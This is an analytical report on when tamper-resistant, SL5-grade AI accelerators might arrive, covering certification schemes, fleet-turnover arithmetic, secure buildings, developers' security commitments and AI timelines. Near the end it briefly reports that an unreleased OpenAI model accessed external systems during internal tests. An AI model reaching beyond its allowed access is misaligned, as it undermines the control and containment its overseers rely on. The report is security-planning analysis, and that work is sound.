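The Common Criteria are an international framework for evaluating the security of many kinds of product. The manufacturer writes a document called a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the features that resist them. A laboratory then checks the product against it. Evaluation assurance levels (EALs) run from 1 to 7 and mainly measure how thoroughly the laboratory examines the design and the evidence. EAL7 requires formal methods, which would suit an accelerator's isolation circuits better than its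 sensors.

In a separate part of the evaluation, laboratories score attacks by the time, expertise, equipment, access and knowledge of the design they require. The most demanding grade requires resistance to an attacker with "high" potential. Smart card manufacturers regularly seek this grade, so specialists already know how to attack small secure chips with lasers and probes. They would have to adapt these methods to an accelerator package that contains many dies and needs liquid cooling to run normally.

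The security target creates the same problem as the FIPS boundary. Nvidia currently excludes "sophisticated" physical attacks from its threat model. If it wrote the same exclusion into a security target, a Blackwell GPU could in principle earn a certificate that didn't cover attacks that involve opening the package.

Neither scheme has to delay the first accelerator, because the draft does not require either for the chip. If a later version required one, certification would be hard to fit into the annual release of new chips. A FIPS certificate applies to particular versions of hardware and firmware. A validation that took twelve months would end as the next generation went on sale, and a security fix in the meantime could require another review. NIST has a project to automate parts of the process because validation has lagged behind new products.

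### Why a pass would not prove resistance to an OC5 attacker

A civilian laboratory has a limited budget and stops when the evaluation is complete. Suppose it assigns five people for three months, or 15 person-months. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people working for two years has 24,000. The operation would direct most of that effort at networks, staff and suppliers, but even 1% of it would be 240 person-months on the chip, 16 times the laboratory's effort. The state's specialists may also know methods the laboratory has never seen.

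A pass would still be useful evidence. In an invented example, a forecaster gives a new chip a 30% chance of resisting an OC5 attack. Every chip that can resist the attack passes the laboratory's test, but so do 60% of those that cannot. A pass then raises the probability to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60), or about 42%. If a more capable team passed only 15% of the weak chips, a pass would raise it to about 74%. The value of a certificate therefore depends heavily on the testers' skill.

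Testing a sample of chips on delivery can find a design fault that all the chips share, but it easily misses a few chips that someone has altered. If an attacker tampers with 10 accelerators in a delivery of 10,000 and the buyer examines 100 at random, the chance of examining even one altered chip is about 10%. For a 90% chance, the buyer would have to examine about 2,060 chips, and would also need a test that could recognise the alteration.

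The draft asks for physical inspection as well as electronic tests, and refers buyers to NIST's supply-chain guidance for methods including X-ray imaging and materials analysis. These methods may reveal a substituted part, but they would not reveal a weak tamper sensor in a genuine chip, because the chip would match its design.

### The SL5 draft and NIST's own work

Independent assessors cannot yet issue certificates against the SL5 draft. It is a partial overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so it changes or adds to selected controls and leaves the rest as they are. Version 0.1 covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete version on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information, but have left the detailed comparison to future revisions.

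The draft also leaves many decisions to the organisation using it. Each organisation chooses its own value for any NIST control setting that the draft doesn't specify, including the strength of tamper protection.

For buildings, the draft lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager act as the accrediting authority. The company doesn't have to wait for a government inspector, but the person who decides works for an employer that may be eager to start using the building. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* asks whether private self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. Accelerators have no corresponding authority, public or private.

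Building prototypes may settle some of these questions before a committee does. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the SL5 team is building prototypes of mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. These could show which requirements conflict in daily use, such as those for repairs and tamper alarms. However, any prototype built now must use accelerators that do not yet meet the draft.

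NIST is also working on confidential computing, at a less demanding level. In May 2026 it published an initial draft of *Hardware-Enabled Security* (IR 8320E; Bartock, Souppaya and Knoll, 2026) and took public comments until 13 July. The draft describes a prototype that runs an encrypted AI model on sample health data in the cloud. The customer sets up a virtual machine with a TEE, a remote service checks its attestation, and a second service applies the customer's rules before releasing the key that decrypts the model.

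The draft IR 8320E could help developers build the key-release service that a weight enclave needs. But it describes its prototype as "only one possible way" to solve the problem and sets no minimum strength for chips. It focuses on protecting data from malware, other customers and the cloud provider's privileged software. A final version would therefore help companies reach SL4 more than SL5.

### Who could test an accelerator at state level

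The manufacturer can test at the lowest cost, because it has the full design and can open as many chips as it likes, but it has a commercial reason to stop before finding a fault that would delay the product. University researchers are freer to publish but have less access to the chips. A commercial laboratory can get both the chips and the design under contract, though the company that pays for the test usually decides what it covers.

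Governments have the strongest testers, and Nevo proposes two ways to use them. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would maintain his proposed test sites for AI hardware. Separately, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test strategically important AI systems every three months by attacking them, using undisclosed software flaws, physical intrusion, deception and insiders' credentials. Nevo says commercial testers cannot replicate some of the agencies' techniques.

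The quarterly exercises would test a whole facility better than the test sites would, but they might reveal little about the accelerator, because a team that can enter with a stolen password has no reason to spend a year opening chips. The test sites would examine the hardware directly, but CISA and CAISI would not automatically have the intelligence agencies' methods. To test an accelerator against state-level attacks, the government would need to bring NSA specialists and their equipment to the test site or send the chips to the NSA.

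The agencies may be reluctant to do this, because an attack that works on an American accelerator might also work on a foreign chip, and an agency that told the manufacturer about it could lose a source of intelligence. Even a cooperative agency might publish only that the chip had passed. American developers might accept that verdict, but a foreign customer could reasonably suspect that the NSA had found a flaw and kept it secret.

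Government testers would help most if they started with experimental sensors. If they waited for the first production chips, a serious fault could postpone independent confirmation until a year or more after the chips first shipped, even though the certificate itself caused no delay.

The SL5 draft could delay the chip more than the missing protocols or the validation queue, because it does not specify which attacks a sensor must defeat or for how long. A manufacturer can design its own protocols, but it needs that specification to choose a suitable sensor. The Task Force could settle this by requiring FIPS 140-3 Level 4 around everything that holds readable weights, or by defining a tougher attack test with government help. Otherwise, a manufacturer that accepted the whole draft in January 2027 would have to guess how much protection its customers would later consider enough.

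## From first shipments to a protected fleet

Accelerators that meet every requirement in the SL5 draft will probably first ship in 2031 or later, when millions of older ones will still be running. A developer could probably buy enough of the new ones for a single weight enclave within weeks or months, and might wait longer for a suitable building than for the chips. Protecting a whole fleet could take from under a year to more than four years. Much of that range comes from uncertainty about how fast the industry will still be growing.

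### The arithmetic of fleet turnover

New accelerators can outnumber old ones without replacing any. Analysts usually measure the installed stock in H100 equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Suppose this stock grows by a factor g each year, operators retire nothing, and every new accelerator has the protection from a certain date. Then t years after that date, the stock is g^t times its original size, so the old accelerators make up g^(−t) of it and the protected share is 1 − g^(−t).

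For example, a stock of 10 million units that grows 2.5-fold each year reaches 25 million after one year, of which 15 million (60%) are new. After two years it reaches 62.5 million, of which 84% were added since the start.

| Yearly growth factor | Protected after one year | After two years | Time to reach 50% | Time to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.5 | 33% | 56% | 1.7 years | 5.7 years |

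If only a fraction f of new accelerators has the protection, the protected share becomes f × (1 − g^(−t)), which never exceeds f. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. If Nvidia kept a 60% share of new capacity and were the only company to add the protection, the protected share would be 36% after one year and 50% after two, at a growth factor of 2.5. If Nvidia protected only a special version that made up a tenth of all new capacity, the share after two years would be about 8%.

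The formula also assumes that the new product takes over sales on its first day. Epoch AI's sales estimates imply that Hopper made up about 8% of the AI computing power Nvidia sold in the third quarter of 2022, 70% two quarters later and 87% the quarter after that. Becoming the majority of the installed stock takes longer. Epoch AI found that older Nvidia generations tend to fall below half of the company's cumulative computing power about four years after their introduction, while that total grows 2.3-fold a year. Nvidia introduced a generation roughly every two years for most of that period, so a successor needed about two years from its own launch to reach a majority. The formula gives ten months, so adding about a year to its results would correct for this.

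### How fast the stock will be growing

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025. Growth has since been somewhat slower, at 2.6-fold over the most recent year according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. Quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant. About 2.5-fold a year is therefore a fair description of current growth.

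This growth comes partly from faster chips and partly from more chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, an older projection, expected the stock to grow 2.25-fold a year, with production growing 1.65-fold and chip efficiency 1.35-fold. A protected generation would therefore reach a majority of computing power before a majority of chips, and the remaining chips matter because a thief needs only one unprotected copy. If the number of chips grew 1.65-fold a year, only 39% would be protected after one year.

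Growth in the 2030s could be much slower. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and says this spending already takes up most of the leading cloud companies' operating profits. If the stock grows 2.5-fold in 2027, and spending then stays level while each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year, in line with the historical trend, the growth factor falls to 1.8 in 2028, 1.6 in 2029 and 1.5 in 2030. The second row of the first table therefore shows roughly what would happen if investment merely stopped rising.

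If every accelerator sold from January 2031 had the protection and spending stayed flat, the protected share would reach 29% by the end of 2031, 49% by the end of 2032 and 62% by the end of 2033. With 2.5-fold growth, it would pass half before the end of 2031. If the slow start of a new generation added a year, the share would pass half between 2032 and 2034. A later first shipment would delay these dates by at least as much.

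Shortages could also slow growth, even if buyers have the money. Memory has risen to nearly two-thirds of the component cost of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Power is another limit. OpenAI's data-centre capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the low double digits of gigawatts, so it needs new power connections as well as new chips. Packaging, the step that joins memory and compute dies, could become a bottleneck, especially for protected accelerators, because adding a layer of tamper sensors would probably make packaging more work.

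Scarcity of compute also gives operators a reason to keep their old machines. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. The hourly price of renting a GPU had risen by about 30% that year.

### How long old accelerators stay in use

Large operators now spread the cost of their servers over five or six years, up from three or four (Cooper 2026, *Hyperscaler depreciation*). These periods are the companies' own estimates of how long they will use the equipment. In 2025 Amazon cut its estimate for some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of AI development in a filing reproduced in Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years at about the same time. Companies can also retire equipment before the estimated period ends, as Amazon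 did when it recorded charges of about $920 million for early retirements.

Critics think the true lifespan is much shorter. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts it at one to three years, partly because an unnamed Google architect said that heat and electrical stress wear GPUs out. Fortune (2026) reports a related economic argument that a chip becomes obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its costs, even if it still works.

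Evidence from actual fleets mostly favours longer lives. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) traces the claim about wear to a single post from 2024 and compares it with records from a research cluster where staff replaced 0.36% of Nvidia A100s and 0.82% of H100s a year. Cloud companies retired three older Nvidia models seven to nine years after launch. An A100, first sold in 2020, still rents for at least $1.02 an hour and costs about $0.40 an hour to run, and one cloud company has signed an A100 contract that runs until 2029. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Goedecke treats such company statements as anecdotes, but the companies have direct knowledge of their own fleets.

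Retiring old accelerators raises the protected share because they lack the protection. If operators retire every accelerator after L years and the stock has long grown at a steady rate, the share is (1 − g^(−t)) / (1 − g^(−L)) until t reaches L. The table gives this share two years after all new accelerators gain the protection.

| Yearly growth factor | Retired after 3 years | Retired after 6 years | Retired after 9 years |
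|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 90% | 84% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 79% | 61% | 57% |

Zeoli modelled GPU fleets for a different purpose and found that 61% of the cards in a fleet growing 50% a year are two years old or younger, which matches the middle of the lower row. At today's growth, the choice among the disputed service lives changes the result by only six percentage points, though it matters more if growth slows.

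Service life has a much larger effect on when the last unprotected machines leave use. An accelerator sold in December 2030 and used for eight years would run until the end of 2038. A developer does not have to wait that long, because it can keep its most dangerous model off old accelerators and use them for other work. But it may not be able to get rid of them early. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing power through long contracts, so chips stay in its fleet for several years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

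### Why delivery is not the same as protection

Sales figures overstate the number of chips in use. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took it about three months, and had cut this to weeks by late that year. A buyer that follows the SL5 draft would also need time to test a sample of the chips for security.

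The owner must then switch the protection on and leave it on. Nvidia measured a resulting 1.0 to 7.5% loss of throughput. For a fleet the size of OpenAI's at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100 equivalents, that would be like losing 17,000 to 130,000 H100s. An engineer short of capacity could recover the lost throughput by changing a setting, and nobody could tell from the number of chips sold.

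Software can delay the use of a protection even when everyone wants it. Nvidia, for example, took about two years to extend confidential computing from one GPU to eight. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues would also burden the developer's own programmers, because it prohibits interactive coding inside a weight enclave, where only tested and signed code may run. An engineer could no longer open a session on a failing training run and try out a fix, so the developer would need new tools before moving its main work into the enclave.

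These losses multiply together. If the stock of accelerators grows 2.5-fold a year, 60% of new accelerators have the protection, and owners use it on half of those, then 25% of the stock is protected after two years (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.84), compared with 84% under the simple formula.

### The buildings

The draft also requires buildings of a kind that AI companies do not normally use. It adapts ICD 705, the US intelligence community's construction rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive information. Walls, floor and ceiling must form one continuous barrier, and openings for cooling, power and fire suppression must not weaken it. Windows are prohibited unless safety codes require them. Every entrance must have two interlocking doors to stop anyone following an authorised person inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the protected material.

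The building must also block side channels through electromagnetic signals and the power supply. This is harder in an AI data centre than in an ordinary secure office because large amounts of coolant and power have to cross the barrier. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to include as much of this protection as possible from the start, because they expect retrofitting on short notice to fail.

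They write that such construction must be "planned years in advance" but do not say how many years. The closest published times are for ordinary sites. Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, grew from 100,000 to 200,000 H100 equivalents between September 2024 and February 2025, according to Epoch AI. That is a minimum time for adding capacity at an existing site, and it does not show how long a builder would need to put up a shielded hall, install the alarms and get the site approved.

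Suppose, as an illustration, that preparing an enclave takes three years. If the chip ships in mid-2031, a company that started in mid-2028 is ready for it, while one that waits for the chip to ship opens its enclave in 2034, by which time most of the world's accelerators might already have the protection. Starting early also has a drawback, because new chips may need different power and cooling, as *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) points out. The company would have to get the racks' dimensions and heat output from the manufacturer years before delivery, or build with plenty of room to spare.

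### One enclave compared with a fleet

Holding a single copy of a model takes few accelerators. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and each accelerator has 200 gigabytes of memory, ten can store the weights and a few more can hold intermediate results. A company that only wanted to keep a dangerous model for occasional study could do so with one or two racks.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes a larger enclave. Its main user would be a company approaching fully automated AI research, where the model is worth more as a researcher inside the company than as a product. Such a company would run thousands of copies of the model at once, and also train and modify it, all inside an enclave because this work needs direct access to the weights.

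Chip supply is unlikely to delay the first enclave of 100,000 H100 equivalents for long, unless other buyers claim the chips first. An enclave of that size would match Colossus 1 in September 2024 and have about 6% of OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which makes TPUs with Google, shipped chips equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, it would ship enough for the enclave in less than five days. A manufacturer producing protected accelerators at a tenth of that rate would need about six and a half weeks.

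Training a frontier model in the 2030s may take far more than 100,000 H100 equivalents, and they may all have to be at one site. The draft requires encrypted physical media for large transfers between enclaves. Couriers can deliver a finished model this way, but accelerators that train a model together exchange data constantly. Thiergart and colleagues write that training across several sites may prove infeasible under this rule. If so, the largest model a company can train under SL5 depends on the capacity of its largest protected building. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a secure building designed for today's largest training run could be far too small by the time it opens.

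A protected fleet would need many such buildings and the staff to run them. If two cleared people had to be present at a site around the clock, the site would need more than eight full-time employees for this alone, before allowing for holidays and illness. Fifty sites would need over 400 such employees, and the draft requires the most thorough vetting for all of them.

### When the model also serves the public

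Companies do not publish a full breakdown of how they use their computing power, so this split is illustrative. A developer has 100 units, of which 30 train its most capable model and run it internally, 40 serve models to the public, and 30 run experiments on other models. Cloud partners use another 25 units to serve the same models to their own customers. That figure is based on Epoch AI's estimate that such services might add about 25% to OpenAI's total, and at most 50%.

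If the developer keeps its most capable model to itself, 30 of the 125 units (24%) handle that model's weights. If all public services run on the model, 95 units (76%) do. If half of the public services run on it and the rest use weaker models, the share is 50%.

The result depends most on how much of the public service uses the protected model. Going from none to all changes the share by 52 percentage points. The other two assumptions were tested with all public services on the protected model. Varying the developer's own public use from 20 to 60 units, with experiments making up the difference, changes the share by 32 points. Doubling the partners' contribution to 50 units changes it by only 4. The first assumption is also the one the developer controls, because it can decide which model customers get.

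The next table shows how soon protected accelerators could cover each need, estimated with the turnover formula. The estimates assume that the developer and its partners assign every protected accelerator to the model that needs it. They leave out the slow start of a new generation and all installation and construction delays.

| Use of the most capable model | Share needed | Growth 2.5, all new chips protected | Growth 1.5, all new chips protected | Growth 1.5, 60% of new chips protected |
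|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal only | 24% | 4 months | 8 months | 15 months |
| Internal and half of public service | 50% | 9 months | 21 months | 4.4 years |
| Internal and all public service | 76% | 19 months | 3.5 years | Never |

Individual developers could do better or worse than these figures. OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, protected chips would provide 76% of it in just over a year if all its new chips had the protection. The choice of supplier may matter more than growth. OpenAI has mostly used Nvidia chips, and if it continues to, protection from Nvidia alone would cover most of its purchases. Anthropic had at least a million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and about 500,000 of them were Amazon's Trainium2 chips at a single campus. Anthropic would need Amazon to add the protection too, or would have to move its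 most capable model to other hardware.

The company also needs secure buildings for more than the compute that handles the weights. The draft allows experiments that the model designs and runs to take place outside the weight enclaves, but only within the wider SL5 network, whose facilities must meet the same construction rules. If the 30 units of experiments belong there, a developer that keeps its model internal needs secure buildings for 60 of the 125 units, or 48%, although only 24% handle the weights.

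Protected accelerators would make the public copies harder to steal, but a public service would still not meet the draft standard, because the SL5 network has no connection to any outside network. A developer that wants SL5 for its most capable model therefore has to offer the public a different model. In this example, that reduces the need for protected accelerators back to 24%.

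## Whether the hardware would arrive before the capabilities that need it

If the leading developers are roughly right about their own models, AI systems that can do most AI research on their own will probably exist before any accelerator meets the SL5 Task Force's full list. If such systems take until the 2040s, chip designers have plenty of time. The answer depends more on AI forecasts than on chip schedules. It also depends on which security standard applies, because Anthropic and OpenAI have promised less than SL5 even for their most dangerous models.

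### Which capabilities call for SL5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the draft standard mainly for a company close to fully automated AI research. Models at that stage could help build their own successors, so a state would have a strong reason to steal them or to stop a rival from using them. But the draft sets no threshold for which models need SL5. Each organisation decides for itself, so two companies with equally capable models could decide differently.

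Anthropic has published a more exact definition. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, AI research counts as automated once either of these conditions holds:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
- AI progress has become twice as fast as it would have been without much help from AI, and automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the change.

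Suppose that in a normal year developers train with three times as much computing power and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Progress that is "twice as fast" would fit two such years into one, for an improvement of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity, which doesn't necessarily double progress. A company whose engineers write code twice as fast with AI may therefore still be well short of the threshold.

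Other capabilities could also make theft very dangerous. For example, someone who stole a model that finds unknown flaws in well-defended software could immediately use it in cyberattacks. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) proposes military-grade protection for high-risk models, identified by features such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making. It leaves the exact thresholds to a government task force, so forecasters cannot yet estimate when models will reach them.

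### What the developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that in its first policy, from September 2023, the company committed to introducing stricter safeguards, including some against the theft of weights, if a model exceeded a certain capability. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry.

| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
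|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its existing protections, called ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" |
| Automating AI research | Complete experimental security projects and monitor all critical development work | Security roughly in line with SL4 |

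The table has no row for cyber capabilities and does not include SL5. Anthropic adds that it cannot commit to the right-hand column unilaterally. It argues that if one developer stopped to secure its models while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic promises to delay development if it clearly leads and cannot make a strong safety case, but only while it believes its lead is significant.

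Recommending SL4 for automated research seems to conflict with Anthropic's goal of having a strong argument that even teams backed by top-tier states could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. SL4 is meant to stop operations only up to OC4, and a model that automates AI research would be an obvious target for an OC5 operation. The explanation may be that Anthropic would match security to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so members would not have to guard against theft by one another. SL4 might then be enough if all the leading cyber powers had joined, but probably not otherwise.

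Existing protections do not cover some of the hardest attacks. In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard covers, according to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has at least considered the accelerator's role. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), its candidate security projects in February 2026 included a study of whether confidential computing could cover all of model research and development. The two projects it had begun by April were a small prototype of a highly secure research environment and a method for verifying which weights had produced an output. In May it moved the deadline for the prototype's first phase from that month to September. It also doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might appear.

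By October, Anthropic (2026) reported in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that the prototype was running, though without physical security to match, and that it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future". This is progress since May, but if Anthropic's earlier doubts prove right, even the network would be late, although it needs no new chips.

OpenAI's commitments are harder to compare with RAND's levels. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas, including biology and cybersecurity. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a High model could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical model could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches either threshold, and also during development if the model is Critical. Protection during development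 matters especially for the accelerator, because the chips hold readable weights throughout training.

The framework gave little detail about those safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, notes that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical capabilities. In the Substack version, the critic also wishes the company had adopted SL5 as a goal and named the attackers it expected to resist. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

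OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, lists some of its protections for unreleased weights. They include encryption in storage and in transit, approval by several people, detailed logs and constant monitoring. The list mentions neither a RAND level nor state attackers. It also omits encryption or isolation while the accelerator is using the weights, which an SL5-capable chip would provide. OpenAI calls the list non-exhaustive, so the company may have protections it has not published.

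Hardware that meets the standard Anthropic recommends may be available soon. RAND's SL4 benchmark requires confidential computing, which Nvidia already sells, although a developer that uses other chips may not have it. No existing accelerator meets the Task Force's standard. The frameworks also give manufacturers little reason to hurry, because none commits a company to buying SL5-capable accelerators at any level of AI capability.

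### When the capabilities might arrive

Published dates for advanced AI range from 2027 to 2050, partly because they refer to different events. Anthropic considers it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (2026) gives March 2028 as its target for an automated AI researcher.

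The Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked about a much broader event in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the arrival of AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median answer was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting events. Both answers assume that such AI arrives before 2100.

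| Event | Source | Date | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates or dramatically accelerates top research teams | Anthropic, October 2026 | As soon as early 2027 | Possibility, without a probability |
| AI autonomously builds its next generation | Anthropic's chief executive, quoted by Thiergart and colleagues in March 2026 | Perhaps only 1–2 years away | Possibility, without a probability |
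| An automated AI researcher | OpenAI, September 2026 | March 2028 | Target |
| AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | Conditional median forecast |

The panel's median date of 2050 assumes that such AI arrives before 2100. The panel's median chance of that was 80%, so the unconditional chance by 2050 is roughly 40% rather than 50%. The definition also requires competence in fields such as law, but a state would want to steal an AI system that could take over AI research even if it lacked that competence. The panel's median is therefore probably much too late as an estimate of when SL5 will be needed. The Institute has also written that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

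The companies' dates may be too early. Developers know their unreleased models better than outsiders do, but ambitious dates help them recruit staff and raise money. "Plausible" could mean a 10% chance or a 50% chance, and OpenAI may miss its target. People who promote SL5 have a similar reason to prefer early dates. The Institute for Security and Technology, for example, justifies the Task Force's work with predictions of human-level AI within one to three years.

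The weights need protection before any of these events because they exist during training. Suppose OpenAI meets its target in March 2028 with a model that took six months to train. The accelerators would have to protect that model's weights starting in September 2027. The fastest chip schedule supported by any evidence leads to a first deployment in about June 2028, nine months too late.

A developer may also fail to notice when it starts to need the hardware. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for AI research that it used at the time. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like. If a company recognises only months later that it has crossed the threshold, its most valuable weights will have had weaker protection during those months.

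Cyber capabilities that need this hardware may already exist. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was about to release. It placed GPT-6 Astra at that level in September. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers. That model was also rated Critical, up from High for its predecessor.

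An unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems during internal tests, and eWeek reports that the company then tightened network access and permissions and paused its largest planned training run of one type. This immediate response had little to do with accelerators. The new controls mainly stop a model from reaching the outside world, though some would also hinder a thief. If a Critical cyber model needs SL5, the hardware is already late. The case for waiting is stronger for cyber models than for research models, because software makers can fix reported flaws, which makes a stolen model less powerful.

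### Comparing two uncertain dates

Arnold writes that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while AI models advance in months. This difference makes it likely that the hardware will arrive late, but it doesn't give a probability. To estimate one, a forecaster can divide the possible dates for the hardware and for the need into periods, then add up the probabilities of all the combinations in which the hardware arrives in a later period than the need.

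In the following illustration, the hardware has a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 25% in 2029, 25% in 2030 and 30% later. The third column gives the chance that it arrives after the period in the first column.

| Need arrives | Chance | Chance that hardware is later | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| 2028 | 25% | 80% | 20% |
| 2029 | 20% | 55% | 11% |
| 2030 | 10% | 30% | 3% |
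| After 2030 | 25% | Counted as 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | 54% |

The hardware arrives after the capabilities that need it in 54% of cases. This figure counts the hardware as on time in the 20% of cases where both dates fall in the same period, even if the need arises in January and the chip ships in December. If the hardware were late in half of those cases, the total would rise to 64%.

The hardware dates in this example are also earlier than those in the engineering schedules, under which the complete chip will probably arrive in 2031 or later. The right-hand column of the next table therefore uses chances of 5% for 2028, 10% for 2029, 15% for 2030 and 70% for 2031 or later. The date when the hardware is needed varies by row.

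| Chance of need in 2027 / 2028 / 2029 / 2030 / later | Late, original hardware dates | Late, slower hardware dates |
|---|---|---|
| 40 / 30 / 15 / 5 / 10% | 74% | 85% |
| 20 / 25 / 20 / 10 / 25% | 54% | 68% |
| 5 / 10 / 10 / 10 / 65% | 22% | 30% |

Changing the date of need moves the result by more than 50 percentage points, while changing the hardware dates moves it by 8 to 14. The hardware dates matter less because the hardware is slow to arrive in both columns. Even if a manufacturer guaranteed delivery in 2028, the hardware would be late in the 20% of middle-row cases where it is needed in 2027.

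The bottom row depends heavily on the counting rule. With slower hardware, both dates fall after 2030 in about 46% of cases, and the calculation counts the hardware as arriving in time in all of them. That is reasonable for someone who expects the need around 2050 but too generous for someone who expects it in 2032, when the chip might still be in development.

All these figures assume that the two dates are independent, which is unlikely. Faster AI could shorten chip design, and a theft or an alarming new model could persuade a government to pay for secure hardware. Suppose the chance of hardware arriving in 2028 doubles from 20% to 40% if the need arises in 2027 or 2028. The original total of 54% would then fall only to 49%, because a chip that arrives in 2028 is still too late for a need in 2027.

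If the dates move together, the hardware can be late more often, but the delays are much shorter. Suppose both dates keep their original chances, but the earliest need is paired with the earliest hardware, and so on in order to the latest of each. The hardware then usually arrives one year after the need, so it is late in 70% of cases, compared with 54% when the dates are independent. Delays of two or more calendar years occur in at most 5% of cases, compared with at least 36% for independent dates under the same counting rule. For a developer, the shorter delays could matter more than the higher chance of a delay, since it is easier to hold back a model or rely on guards for one year than for several.

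Rapid AI progress could shorten the design work, but it could also delay the hardware by making companies less willing to include the protection. As models become more valuable, buyers want more chips, and a manufacturer with limited packaging capacity may drop a sensor that slows production.

### How much a late arrival would matter

A manufacturer has to decide when to start before anyone knows which forecast is right, and each year of waiting delays the chip by about a year. If the need arises around 2050, as the slower forecasts suggest, the manufacturer could wait for a better standard and firm orders and still finish in time. But even in the bottom row of the table, the need arises by the end of 2029 in 25% of cases. The slower forecasts are a good argument against paying any price for a chip in 2028, but a weaker one against starting the research, which takes the longest and costs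 far less than a finished product.

Another reply is that stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. If a model's advantage over freely available ones halves every eight months, only an eighth of that advantage remains after two years. A two-year gap in protection would then expose two years' worth of models, but most of the harm to the developer's competitive position would soon fade.

This reply is strongest for a model used mainly to serve customers. It is much weaker for a model that can do AI research, because a thief can use the stolen copy to develop better models even as the copy itself becomes outdated. This would take a great deal of computing power, so the danger comes mainly from states and large companies that already have it.

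Thiergart argued in her 2025 talk that even if China caught up and had no need to steal American weights, each side would have a growing incentive to sabotage the other's models as AI research became automated. A developer that lost a few weeks or months at that point might never regain its position, though she acknowledged that nobody knows how long a delay that would take. Other states with strong cyber forces could have their own reasons to attack.

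If she is right, the accelerator remains useful after the secrecy of the weights has lost much of its value, but different features matter. Signed firmware and signed workload programs make it harder to change how a model trains or runs, while memory encryption and tamper sensors mainly prevent someone from reading the weights. A manufacturer that can deliver the signatures several years before the sensors would therefore reduce the risk of sabotage in the meantime.

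### Attackers become stronger as well

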